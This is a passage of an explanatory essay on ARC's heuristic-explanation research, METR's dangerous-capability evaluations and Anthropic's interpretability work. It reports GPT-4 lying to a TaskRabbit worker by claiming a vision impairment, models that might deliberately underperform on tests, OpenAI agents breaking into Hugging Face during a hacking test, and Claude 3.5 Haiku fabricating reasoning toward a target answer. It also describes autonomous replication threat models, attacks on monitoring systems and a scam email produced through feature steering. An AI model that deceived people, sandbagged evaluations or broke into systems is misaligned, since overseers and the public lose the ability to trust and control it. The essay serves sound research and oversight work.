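This is a serious gap because anomaly detection was the most direct route from explanations back to ELK. It was meant to catch a theft even when the camera footage looked normal. Estimating the probability of a catastrophe requires a detector that recognizes catastrophes, and ARC acknowledges that a model smarter than the detector could fool it. ARC believes its research can eventually solve this problem too, but its work on matching sampling assumes a detector and focuses on estimating how often it would go off.

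### Christiano's return

Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026 and planned to spend most of the next six months on this research. He divides ARC's bet into two claims, one of which is that everything a computation does has a good explanation. For example, if simulated billiard balls keep gathering on one side of the table, he expects that someone can eventually work out why.

The other claim is that explaining a behaviour isn't much harder than finding it. Working by hand, mathematicians have discovered thousands of surprising patterns and reliably explained them. Gradient descent now finds much more complicated behaviours, so Christiano hopes it could find their explanations as well. He considers this claim much riskier than the first. The history of mathematics is only modest evidence for it, since mathematicians can choose problems that look tractable, while ARC has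 to explain whatever training produces.

ARC's leader gives it about a 10% chance of reaching its ambitious goals, which would require finding explanations of trained models automatically and efficiently, extending the method to models trained on real-world data, and answering questions about those models that sampling can't. Matolcsi recalled that people at ARC usually gave the ambitious plans a 10–20% chance of success. The two estimates may not cover the same goals, but they don't suggest that the progress since 2025 has made ARC's leader more confident.

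Christiano sees a significant probability that, if the bet is going to fail, ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months, which would be in 2027. The clearest sign of success would be a method that beats sampling on trained networks. ARC says such a method is difficult to design even for tiny networks.

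## How ARC's evaluation team became METR

ARC's theorists worked mostly on paper, but from 2022 ARC also had a team that tested the newest models directly. Its leader, Beth Barnes, had worked at DeepMind and OpenAI. She wanted somebody to check whether an AI system was dangerous before its developer gave it internet access, and preferably before anyone built it.

The reasons a small theory organization took this on are partly guesswork. Barnes and Christiano had both worked at OpenAI, and starting a team inside an existing nonprofit is much easier than founding a new one. Christiano also co-wrote *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023), which described the team's methods. But the work didn't use heuristic arguments or anything else the theorists had developed. It needed software engineers and the cooperation of AI companies,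 neither of which the theorists needed.

### From a threat to a test

Barnes's team, ARC Evals, concentrated on the risk that an AI would seize power by itself. In *Crash Testing GPT-4* (2023), Barnes explains that most technologies do limited damage because a person has to decide when to use them, and that this limit is much weaker for an AI that can act without people. The team set its threshold well short of a catastrophe. It asked whether a model could plausibly copy itself to another server and earn the money to keep running, assuming nobody tried to stop it. Kinniment and colleagues added the ability to cope with unfamiliar obstacles, and called these abilities together "autonomous replication and adaptation".

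In the podcast interview *34 - AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (Filan, 2024), Barnes describes how her team gets from a worry like this to an experiment:

1. Tell a specific story about how something very bad could happen.
2. Work out what the model would have to do in that story, such as finding enough computing power to run a copy of itself.
3. Turn those activities into a realistic task, which might take weeks and cost thousands of dollars to run.
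4. Find shorter, cheaper tasks that still contain the hard parts.

The tests become less realistic along the way, partly because testers can't let a model commit real crimes. Luck also affects the scores. An Anthropic engineer who tried one of the tasks scored nothing after spending the whole time on an ambitious approach that didn't work. A cruder attempt would have earned some points, so the score was a poor measure of the engineer's ability. A model's failure can be just as uninformative.

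Barnes thinks it is too hard to reliably identify the one ability that models still lack, although testing only for that ability would be quicker. She agreed with Filan's suggestion that people have no good theory of how networks think, and so can reason much better about tasks. Her colleagues at ARC were trying to develop such a theory, and her team needed tests that would work without it.

### The GPT-4 and Claude evaluations

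OpenAI and Anthropic let the team test GPT-4 and Claude, and Barnes published the first account in March 2023. The testers described a task and the available tools, then watched the model try to carry it out. When it failed, they considered whether slightly better tools would have let it succeed, supplied them and tried again.

GPT-4 had no good way to use the web at the time, so a person followed its browsing instructions. In the best-known test, it had to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. It asked for help from a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do small jobs. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 reasoned that it shouldn't reveal that it was, and claimed to have a vision impairment.

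The story is good evidence that GPT-4 could come up with a useful lie, but weaker evidence that it could act alone. Testers sometimes chose the best of several actions a model proposed, or corrected facts it had made up, to estimate what a somewhat better version could do. A model that fails even with this help is probably safe by this test, but one that succeeds might have failed without it.

GPT-4 impressed Barnes by quickly understanding a confusing arrangement of servers, programs and tools, but it was worse at adapting what it knew to the situation. Given a phishing task (tricking people with fraudulent messages), it could list the necessary steps but did them in the wrong order, as if it were writing an article to warn potential victims. Barnes concluded that the systems of early 2023 weren't capable enough to pose very large risks, though she thought this could change quickly. Kinniment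 and colleagues later tested agents built on GPT-4 and Claude on 12 tasks, and the agents completed only the easiest.

The team had poor access to GPT-4. It couldn't fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples of the desired behaviour, so testers had to correct by hand the mistakes they thought fine-tuning would remove. OpenAI acknowledged in its paper on GPT-4 that ARC hadn't tested the final version, which could process more text at once and was better at solving problems. The team had also signed non-disclosure agreements, and had no formal authority to warn anyone if it found something alarming. Barnes later told the careers organization 80,000 Hours that she considered this early work a prototype and wouldn't describe any of it as "meaningful oversight".

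The conclusion about GPT-4 seems to have held up anyway. Before the release, the team forecast how often the public would discover abilities it had missed, and the actual number was at the low end of its forecast. More than a year later, Barnes still couldn't completely rule out that some untried trick would make GPT-4 far more capable.

Testing carried its own risk. The programmer behind Auto-GPT, a popular tool that lets a language model work through a series of tasks by itself, said a description of these evaluations had inspired him. *Managing risks of our own work* acknowledges this but argues that somebody would probably have built a similar tool soon. The team left complete transcripts out of its published report. MIRI had kept most of its results private out of a similar worry, but Barnes came to favour much more openness. She thought AI companies already knew roughly what their models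 could do, so secrecy would mainly keep that information from policymakers and the public.

### Leaving ARC

The team announced on 19 September 2023 that it planned to leave ARC, according to METR's *Updates*. On 4 December it took the name METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, and said it was becoming a standalone nonprofit at the end of its "incubation period".

That is the reason METR gave. It also seems fairly safe to infer that the team had outgrown ARC. In July 2023 the team could have used millions of dollars over the next 18 months, according to Giving What We Can's *ARC Evals*, which reports a $220,000 grant recommended by the charity adviser Longview Philanthropy. The team was also considering whether to certify companies that met voluntary safety standards. A certification service would have fit poorly in an organization whose main purpose was mathematical research,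 and ARC's leaders would have had to spend much of their time on hiring, fundraising and negotiations with AI companies.

After the split, ARC could go back to working only on theory, but it gave up its team's regular contact with the newest models and the work that companies and governments could most easily use. METR got leaders with only one program to run, but it had to raise its own money and compete for staff with the companies whose models it was testing. Barnes said in early 2025 that hiring held METR back more than funding did. METR roughly matched the cash salaries at AI companies but couldn't offer shares, and it was struggling to find even a senior software engineer.

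Independence from AI companies was also a much bigger concern for METR than for a theory group, because an evaluator needs a company's permission to study its unreleased models. Companies let METR use their models for free, and Barnes didn't want its income to depend on pleasing them too. As a warning, she cited the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which earned so much from the energy company Enron that it had good reason to approve Enron's books. She suggested that AI companies pay into a shared fund, so that no evaluator would lose its income by giving one of them a bad result.

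### Responsible scaling policies

A week after announcing the split, the team published its description of responsible scaling policies, which it had helped design. Under such a policy, a company commits in advance to take specific precautions once its models reach certain levels of capability. Anthropic modelled its version on the rules for biology laboratories, where a more dangerous virus requires stricter containment. The company is supposed to use evaluations to determine which level its models have reached.

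By February 2025 METR could list safety policies of this general kind from eight companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. That was a lot of influence for an organization with about ten researchers, but the policies fell short of what Barnes had hoped for. She told 80,000 Hours that their designers had wanted to keep the total risk of an AI catastrophe below 1%. With many releases, each would probably have to carry a risk below 0.1%, since ten at that level would already bring the total to nearly 1%.

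Barnes no longer thought the world was on course for anything like that. She thought it more useful to push for basic precautions that might cut the risk from 30% to 20%, even if nobody had time to check how well they worked.

### The task time horizon

METR is also widely known for a way to measure AI progress in units that people outside the field can understand. Scores on most AI tests are hard to interpret, because a model can excel in a programming contest and still be unable to help with a simple job at work. METR instead times skilled people on a varied set of computer tasks. It then finds the task length, measured in human time, at which a model succeeds half the time, which is called the model's 50% time horizon.

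Suppose a model completes 80% of the tasks that take an expert 15 minutes, 50% of those that take an hour and 20% of those that take four hours. Its time horizon is one hour. It still fails some shorter tasks, and it may need only a few minutes for the ones it completes.

In early 2025 Barnes put the best models at about two hours. The horizon had doubled roughly every six months since 2019, when it was a few seconds, and different ways of analysing the data gave doubling times between three months and a year. She added two corrections that point in opposite directions:

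- **Real work may be harder.** METR needs tasks that a computer can score automatically, and models may be unusually good at those. A 15-minute horizon in the tests might correspond to only five minutes of more typical work.
- **The human comparison is demanding.** METR times people who already have the right expertise for each task, but a single model has to attempt all of them.

Results also depend on how much effort testers put in. On one set of problems about making AI code run faster, published scores suggested that models could improve the speed by only 1–5%. After one METR researcher worked on the setup for four weeks, models could roughly double the speed, for about $30 a problem. Barnes thought a person would charge hundreds of dollars.

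The horizon also gets harder to measure as models improve. To locate the point where a model fails half the time, METR needs enough tasks that the model fails. If the horizon kept doubling every six months from two hours in early 2025, it would reach about 16 hours by mid-2026, and METR would need many tasks that take an expert several days. Barnes told Filan that longer tasks are slower to develop and more likely to have setup problems, and that the experts needed to check the most specialized ones are scarce.

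### Looking inside the companies

METR also came to think that evaluators shouldn't focus on testing models just before release. Someone can steal or misuse a model as soon as it exists, and a company can use it internally for months without telling anyone. Barnes wanted evaluators to review companies' plans before large training runs, criticize their internal safety reports and sometimes work alongside their staff.

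METR was doing some of this by 2026. It still evaluated new models before release, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, but it also reviewed several of Anthropic's internal risk assessments. One of its employees spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. METR reported similar results from OpenAI in October, after working there with Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. Donors committed about $71 million to METR in the six months to August 2026, more than 300 times the grant Longview recommended in 2023.

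In 2023 ARC's evaluation team was asking whether a model could get past a CAPTCHA without help. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. On 28 July METR set out which questions outside investigators should answer when AI agents act against human intent, what access the investigators might need and how they should share their findings. In September METR's president, Chris Painter, submitted written testimony to the US Senate about the break-in, similar risks across the industry and ways to anticipate the next incident.

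### Whether METR's success counts against the theory

ARC's most widely used output came from outside its core bet, but ARC deserves only part of the credit. The evaluation team published its description of scaling policies while leaving ARC and developed the time horizon afterward. Barnes might have started a similar group elsewhere.

Evaluations can be useful within months because they deal with models that already exist, while ARC's theorists were looking for a method that would still work on much more capable ones. A long shot like that will usually look worse than a practical program, even when it is a reasonable bet, so we can't judge from this history whether the theory was worth pursuing.

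Barnes's own doubts about testing are also a reason to want ARC's theory. A capable model might recognize a test for dangerous abilities and deliberately score as low as a harmless model would. Testers can look for this in the reasoning a model writes before it answers, but only if the company lets them see it and the model really reasons in language people can follow. ARC's approach wouldn't require the model to cooperate, but it doesn't yet work on any model METR tests, and METR's success doesn't affect the chances that it ever will.

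## Anthropic's interpretability research, from circuits to feature dictionaries

Olah's team at Anthropic also hoped to catch models that behave well only during tests, by examining the computations inside them. Unlike ARC, it wanted explanations that people could read.

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) called mechanistic interpretability "a big, risky bet". The company hoped that researchers could eventually review a network roughly as programmers review code, and either find something unsafe or give strong guarantees of safety. If Anthropic's other methods worked so well that its models passed even tests designed to tempt them into misbehaving, this could mean either that alignment was easy or that the models had learned to appear aligned. Anthropic thought that telling these cases apart was nearly impossible with other approaches, but "merely very difficult" with interpretability.

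Interpretability was more the team's bet than the company's, since Anthropic also funded other safety research and promised to change direction if another approach looked better.

Anthropic's bet on interpretability would succeed only if networks consist of parts people can understand, those parts connect in ways people can follow, and researchers can map enough of the connections to check how a model reaches its decisions.

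### Three claims about vision networks

Olah had made the case for understandable parts and connections before Anthropic existed, while he was at OpenAI. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, made three claims, based mostly on InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories:

- **Features.** The basic unit of a network is the feature, a direction in its activations. This can be a single neuron or a particular combination of neurons, and people can work out what it responds to.
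- **Circuits.** Weights connect features into circuits, which people can also understand.
- **Universality.** Similar features and circuits form in different networks.

"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" called its three claims about neural networks speculative and compared them to three claims about cells that the biologist Theodor Schwann made in 1839. Two of Schwann's claims survive in modern biology, and the third was badly wrong.

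Their best example was a family of neurons that detect curves. Each neuron responds to a curved edge with a radius of about 60 pixels at one orientation, and together they cover every orientation. When the researchers generated images that activated one of these neurons as strongly as possible, they got curves. When they slowly rotated a photograph of a curve, one neuron stopped responding and the next became active.

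The researchers could also see in the weights how the network detects a curve. Each of these neurons takes input from cruder curve detectors in an earlier layer, through a five-by-five grid of weights. If the earlier detector has the same orientation, the large positive weights in the grid form a curve, so the later neuron becomes active when short pieces of curve line up. If the earlier detector has the opposite orientation, the weights along the curve are negative. They then set all the weights by hand, using only this explanation, and the artificial detectors behaved much like the real ones.

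That is strong evidence that they understood the circuit, because a wrong explanation probably wouldn't have produced a working copy. But the circuit was a small part of one network, and it contained many smaller weights whose role they didn't know. The evidence for universality was only anecdotal, since they had seen just a few simple features, including curve detectors, in several vision networks. Olah and colleagues didn't think the research would be pointless if universality were false, but researchers would then have to study a few important models individually and hope that developers stopped replacing them every year.

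The researchers also found neurons that responded to several seemingly unrelated things. One responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. When a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, a single weight stands for 25 possible connections, and nobody can consider them individually.

One circuit suggested how such neurons form. InceptionV1 has a neuron that detects cars by combining windows at the top with wheels at the bottom. In the next layer, the network spreads this information over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. As long as cars and dogs don't appear together, later layers can still separate them, and the network needs fewer neurons. The researchers called this superposition.

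### Induction heads

At Anthropic the team had to start almost from scratch, because language models are built differently. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and keeps a list of numbers for each one. Attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. MLP layers, which are layers of ordinary neurons, sit between the attention heads and process each token separately. Both add their results to the token's list, so later parts can use them.

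Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, simplified this drastically by studying transformers with at most two layers and no MLP layers. They showed that an attention head's work splits neatly in two. What a head adds to token *i* is

Σ_*j* *A*_*ij* · *W*_O *W*_V *x*_*j*

where *x*_*j* is the list of numbers for token *j*. The number *A*_*ij* is the share of attention that token *i* gives to token *j*, and it depends on one set of weights. The product *W*_O *W*_V comes from another set, and determines what the head copies once the attention is fixed.

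Separating the two halves let the researchers read a one-layer model's rules directly from its weights. One head might raise the probability of "mind" when the text contains "keep" and the latest word is "in", and of "bay" when the latest word is "at". Because the head handles attention and copying separately, it must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". The team found many mistakes of this kind in the weights.

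Even so, the complete table of what one head copies has about 2.5 billion entries for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. Elhage and colleagues thought they understood the one-layer model only the way one understands a very large database. They knew how every entry worked, but nobody could keep them all in mind.

Two-layer models contained something more interesting, a pair of heads that continues a pattern from earlier in the text. Say a story mentions someone called Vanterpool, which the model splits into "Vanter" and "pool", and "Vanter" later appears again:

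1. A head in the first layer has copied information about each token to the token after it, so "pool" carries a record that "Vanter" came before it.
2. At the second "Vanter", a head in the second layer gives most of its attention to the token whose record matches, which is "pool".
3. The second head copies "pool", making it a more likely next token.

The team called the second head an induction head. It also works on repeated sequences of random tokens, so it can't just be using common phrases from the training data.

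This finding would matter more if it also held in large models. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studied 34 transformers during training and reported more than 50,000 tests that each disabled an attention head. The researchers measured in-context learning, the improvement in a model's predictions as it reads more of a text, by comparing its performance on the 500th token and the 50th. In models with more than one layer, most of this ability appeared abruptly early in training, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, and induction heads formed at the same time. When the researchers changed the model's design so that induction heads formed at a different point in training, the improvement occurred at that point too.

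Olsson and colleagues had strong causal evidence that induction heads were responsible for most in-context learning in small models without MLP layers. For large models, their evidence was mainly correlational, and they warned that something else might explain the correlation. The result still gave the team a good reason to continue, since a mechanism it had found in a toy model also turned up in much larger ones.

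The team had made little progress on MLP layers, which hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's weights. The clearest way forward was to find neurons with one meaning each, but these were rare in language models, probably because of superposition.

### More features than neurons

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, invented the features themselves, so they knew exactly what a network should be storing. Each of *n* features is zero with probability *S*, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses these *n* values, *x*, into a smaller number of values, *h*, and then tries to recover them:

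*h* = *Wx*

*x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*)

Here *W* is a table of weights, *W*ᵀ is the same table with its rows and columns swapped, *b* is an adjustable offset, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The loss is Σ *I*_*i*(*x*_*i* − *x*′_*i*)², where *I*_*i* is the importance of feature *i*.

The smallest case has two features and room to store one number. With *W* = [1, −1] and no offset, the network stores the first feature minus the second, so a positive number means the first feature is active and a negative number means the second is.

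| Original features | Stored number | Recovered features |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 and 0 |
| 0 and 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 and 0.5 |
| 0.8 and 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 and 0 |

The scheme fails only when both features are active. If each is active 5% of the time, that happens for one input in 400, and the average squared error is about 0.0008. Storing one feature properly and always guessing the average for the other gives an error of about 0.016, or 19 times as much. If both features were always active, sharing would be worse, with an error of 0.33 against 0.08.

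When the researchers trained networks like this, the networks switched abruptly from one strategy to the other as the features became rarer, much as the mathematics predicted. Sharing was never worthwhile without ReLU.

Networks with more room arranged features in more elaborate patterns. Five equally important, rare features stored in two numbers formed a regular pentagon, with one feature pointing to each corner. Neighbouring corners are 72 degrees apart, so an active feature also registers as each of its two neighbours at about 31% strength (the cosine of 72 degrees). A slightly negative offset removes some of this noise. The two farther corners get a negative signal, which ReLU turns into zero.

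Elhage and colleagues acknowledged that they didn't know how much of this would carry over to real networks. But their work explained why so many neurons have several meanings, and it suggested that superposition is useful in a language model because most facts about the world rarely come up. A model may store information about people whose names appear less than once in a million tokens, and giving each of them a separate neuron would be very wasteful.

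It also threatened the safety case for interpretability. If every feature had its own neuron, researchers could list a model's features by going through its neurons. The team wanted a complete list so that it could make claims about everything a model might do, including dangers that nobody had thought to test for. It hoped to show, for example, that no deception feature takes part in certain circuits. It didn't expect to show that a model has no such feature at all, since a model that understands people probably has to represent deception.

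One possible solution was to build models without superposition. The team had already tried changing the activation function, the simple function each neuron applies to the sum of its inputs. It reported on its research site, the Transformer Circuits Thread, that this increased the share of neurons that seemed to match human concepts. But it also found signs that the change made some features clearer by hiding others. Removing superposition completely would probably make a model much less capable for its size, which a company with competitors has little reason to accept. So the team kept the model as it was and looked for the features after training.

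### How a sparse autoencoder separates features

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites another network's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. For a list of activations *a*, it calculates

*f* = ReLU(*W*_enc *a* + *b*_enc)

*â* = *W*_dec *f* + *b*_dec

The first line gives the strength of every feature in the dictionary, and the second uses those strengths to rebuild the activations. Training minimizes

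*L* = ‖*a* − *â*‖² + *λ* Σ *f*_*i*

where the first term is the reconstruction error and the second is a penalty on the total strength of the active features. A larger *λ* gives a simpler description that is less accurate. Each feature's direction has a fixed length of 1 in this version, since otherwise the autoencoder could avoid the penalty by using tiny strengths and very long directions.

For example, suppose a model has two neurons with activations of 3 and 4, and a dictionary has three features. The first feature points along the first neuron, the second along the second neuron, and the third in the direction (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder can rebuild the activations exactly by using the first feature at strength 3 and the second at strength 4, for a penalty of 7*λ*. It can also rebuild them exactly by using only the third feature at strength 5, for a penalty of 5*λ*. Training favors the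 single feature, even though it doesn't match either neuron.

The penalty also distorts the result. With *λ* = 1, the loss is lowest when the diagonal feature's strength is 4.5 instead of 5, because raising it to 5 would increase the penalty more than it would reduce the reconstruction error.

This loss doesn't measure meaning or what the model does with its activations, so the method has to assume that the features giving the simplest description are the ones the model uses. The toy models made this plausible, because superposition works best when few features are active at once. The assumption still needed testing on a language model.

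### From 512 neurons to Claude 3 Sonnet

In October 2023 the team reported results for a one-layer transformer with only 512 MLP neurons. The team trained dictionaries ranging from 512 to about 131,000 features and studied one with 4,096 in most detail.

These features were much easier to understand than the neurons. One responded to Arabic script, another to DNA sequences and another to base64, a way of writing computer data as ordinary characters. A researcher scored the interpretability of features and neurons out of 14 without knowing which were which, and the median was 12 for features and 0 for neurons. The team also had Claude write explanations of features and neurons and use them to predict when each would be active. The predictions were better for features.

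The researchers tested whether the features affected the model's behaviour by holding one at a high value while the model generated text. When they did this with the base64 feature, the model produced text that looked like base64. This is better evidence than the ratings, since a feature could match a human concept without affecting what the model writes.

The dictionary was incomplete, though. When the team replaced the MLP layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the model kept about 79% of the benefit it normally got from that layer. Larger dictionaries also split features into finer ones. The base64 feature in the smallest dictionary became three features in the 4,096-feature dictionary, and one of these responded mainly to base64 that encoded ordinary text. This discovery was impressive because the researchers hadn't known to look for it, but it also meant that a model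 may not have one definite list of features to complete.

The team decided that its main obstacle was now engineering, and moved to one of Anthropic's commercial models, Claude 3 Sonnet, which was medium-sized for its time. In May 2024 it reported training three dictionaries, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on activations from halfway through the model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a given token.

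Many of the features were surprisingly abstract. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in photographs, although the team had trained the dictionaries only on text. When the researchers held this feature at ten times its normal maximum, Claude claimed to be the bridge. Anthropic let the public talk to this version for a day. The team also found features connected with deception, flattery, insecure code and fraud. When the researchers turned up the feature for scam emails, Claude wrote a scam email that it would normally have refused to write.

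This is good but narrow evidence for the bet. It showed that the method works on more than toy models, and that features can change a large model's behaviour in the expected way. It didn't show that Claude was deceptive, or that researchers could tell if it was. A model needs some representation of scams to recognize one, so finding that feature is only weak evidence of how the model will behave.

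The ratings are weaker evidence than they first appeared. For a few features, the team had a larger model, Claude 3 Opus, score how well the text that activated a feature matched its description, and most of the strongest activations matched well. Other researchers later trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights, which have learned nothing, and found that those features could also get high automated scores. So a high score by itself doesn't show that a feature reflects something the model learned. Google DeepMind's researchers later found practical tasks on which sparse autoencoders did worse than simpler methods.

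### What the dictionaries left out

The team was open about the gaps in its 2024 results:

- **Unexplained activity.** The reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations, which left up to 35% unexplained. Nobody could say that the missing part was harmless.
- **Missing features.** Claude 3 Sonnet could name all the boroughs of London, but the largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of them.
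- **Unused features.** Nearly two thirds of the features in the largest dictionary were never active in a sample of ten million tokens.
- **Cost.** The team expected that finding every feature with its current methods would take far more computing power than training the model in the first place.

Finding features is expensive largely because some concepts are rare. The team found that the rarer a concept was, the larger the dictionary usually had to be to give it its own feature. It roughly estimated that a concept appearing once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion working features. Dangerous behaviour might depend on even rarer concepts, so the most worrying features could be among the last to be found.

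These gaps are a much bigger obstacle to a full code review than to using features to spot particular problems. If researchers find a feature that reliably indicates fraud, they can use it without knowing the other features. But to show that a model contains nothing dangerous, they would need a nearly complete list of its features.

Anthropic has since replaced Claude 3 Sonnet with much more capable models. A dictionary describes the activations of one model, so the team can't simply reuse an old one to inspect a new model.

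A dictionary also doesn't explain how the features work together. Olah's group had read the curve detectors' circuit directly from the weights, which is much harder when features are in superposition. In the pentagon, a weight that responds to one feature also responds to its neighbour at 31% strength, so a diagram of the weights would include a connection between unrelated features. A large model would have huge numbers of these accidental connections, called interference weights, mixed in with the real ones.

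*A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) described interference weights as a central obstacle to explaining how a model works in general. The team turned to attribution graphs mainly to avoid these weights. The graphs show how features influenced one another while a model produced one particular output.

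## Anthropic's attribution graphs and the test of practical use

Olah's team published its work on attribution graphs in two papers in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) explains the method and tests it mostly on a small 18-layer language model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) uses it to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's lightweight commercial model at the time.

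### How to build an attribution graph

To trace how features produce one another, the team trained a substitute for the model's MLP layers, called a cross-layer transcoder, which is made of readable features instead of neurons. Each feature takes its input at one layer and can contribute to the output of that MLP layer and every later one:

*a*_ℓ = JumpReLU(*W*_ℓ *x*_ℓ)

*ŷ*_ℓ = Σ_*k*≤ℓ *D*_*k*→ℓ *a*_*k*

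Here *x*_ℓ is the model's list of numbers for a token at layer ℓ, *a*_ℓ holds the strengths of that layer's features, and *ŷ*_ℓ is the substitute's estimate of the MLP layer's output. *W* and *D* are tables of weights, and JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. As with a sparse autoencoder, training favors accurate estimates that use few features. The largest substitute for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, with about 235 active on an average token.

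The best substitute for the 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on only half of a set of test prompts. To study a particular prompt, the researchers add fixed corrections for the substitute's errors and reuse the original model's attention patterns. The corrected substitute then gives exactly the original's output on that prompt, but these changes guarantee the match, so it isn't evidence that the two models reach the answer in the same way.

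With the corrections and attention patterns fixed, a feature's direct contribution to a later feature is simply its strength times the weight connecting them. In a made-up example, a "Texas" feature has strength 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a "say Austin" feature, while a "capital" feature has strength 3 and a weight of 1. They contribute 2 and 3, so "say Austin" receives 5 in total. In the graph, each active feature is a node and each contribution is an arrow.

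Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so an algorithm prunes the graph. It scores each node by how much it affects the output across all paths, multiplying the shares of input at each step. If one feature supplies half of a second feature's input, and the second supplies 40% of the output's input, that path counts for 20%. Removing the lowest-scoring nodes typically cuts the total to a tenth and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour. Hundreds of nodes may remain, so the researchers group related features by hand and label the groups.

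All of this describes the substitute model. To test whether it also describes the original, the researchers strengthen or suppress a group of features in the original and check whether the other features and the output change as the graph predicts.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas, or it might have memorized a similar sentence.

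In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and the word "capital" activates features that push the model to name a capital. Together these activate "say Austin" features. The graph also has direct arrows from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model seems to use a shortcut alongside the two-step reasoning.

Lindsey and colleagues then tested this on the original model:

- Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but barely affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals.
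- Suppressing "say a capital" made the model give answers that weren't capitals.
- Replacing the "Texas" features with "California" features, which the researchers had found by asking the same question about Oakland, made the model answer "Sacramento".

The swap is the most convincing of these tests, because a model that was only reciting a memorized sentence about Dallas would be unlikely to answer "Sacramento".

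The method is more useful when it reveals something harder to guess than the Texas step. To add 36 and 59, the model uses one set of features to estimate the rough size of the answer and another to work out that it ends in 5, then combines them to get 95. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model confidently answered 98, as if it had kept the rough size and added 9 to itself for the last digit. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should produce 92, but the model answered 91, so this explanation is incomplete.

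A different case matters more for safety. When Claude 3.5 Haiku was given a target answer to a problem, it sometimes worked backwards and made up an intermediate result that would lead to that answer. Someone who read only the written reasoning might have mistaken it for an honest calculation.

### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published examples from the successes and say even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

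The biggest omission is attention. Suppose a story mentions Aunt Sally and a later sentence breaks off after "Aunt". The graph shows that the model outputs "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier, but not why the model attended to that word. The team had already explained this in much smaller models through its work on induction heads, and Ameisen and colleagues concede that their new method could look like a step backwards in this respect. When the model picks option B in a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph doesn't show how it identified 1945 as the correct answer.

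Another gap comes from the corrections for the substitute's errors, which nobody can interpret or trace further back. The researchers asked the model for password-stealing software in scrambled letters, and it refused. Almost every node on the scrambled text was a correction, so they couldn't find out what had triggered the refusal. This is a serious weakness in a safety tool, since strange inputs are often the ones that get models to misbehave.

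The graphs also show only active features. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default and are suppressed by familiar names. A familiar name can suppress them even when the model hasn't learned the fact in question, and the model then makes up an answer. To explain that mistake, researchers have to notice that these features should have been active, but the graph omits them along with tens of millions of other inactive features.

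Researchers can also misread the features they do find. For addition, Ameisen and colleagues could check every feature against all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and they found many mistakes in labels they had based only on ordinary text. Nobody has a similarly complete set of cases for checking features about refusal or deception.

The graphs' predictions are also more reliable over short distances. When the researchers changed a feature, the substitute and the original responded similarly one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over many layers.

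Lindsey and colleagues thought there was a very significant chance that their method would miss the computation that mattered, so finding nothing wrong would be only slight evidence that a model was safe. They also expected to replace the method with a better one. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced that anyone could now make attribution graphs for popular models whose weights are public.

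### Amodei's goal for 2027

In April 2025, a month after the two papers, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei set a much higher standard in *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He wrote that the company aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

He had in mind something like a medical scan. Developers would examine a finished model for tendencies to lie or seek power, weaknesses that let users get around its safeguards, and many other faults. They would correct the faults they found with further training, then scan the model again. He expected these scans to become a key part of how Anthropic tests its most capable models.

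Amodei's main reason was that a deceptive model can behave well in tests. He compared relying on its behaviour to trying to find out whether someone is a terrorist by asking them. He also thought seeing inside models could settle the argument over AI deception, which had become polarized because people who worried about it had mostly theory to point to and no clear example from real use. It might also let developers block whole classes of attack on a model's safeguards, instead of having to discover attacks one at a time.

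The date came from Amodei's forecast of AI progress. He thought AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027, and he considered it basically unacceptable to be totally ignorant of how such systems work.

Amodei's own forecast for interpretability was slower than the company's goal. He would "bet strongly" that it would become a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI within 5–10 years, or between 2030 and 2035. His forecast may refer to a more demanding standard than the goal, but he didn't say for either one which problems count or how often a detector has to work to be reliable. He also didn't say whether the goal's "by 2027" means before the year begins or before it ends. As of October 2026, that leaves either less than three months or almost fifteen.

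### Searching for a planted objective

Anthropic had already tried something close to the scan Amodei described. One group gave a model a hidden problem, and several other teams tried to find out what was wrong with it.

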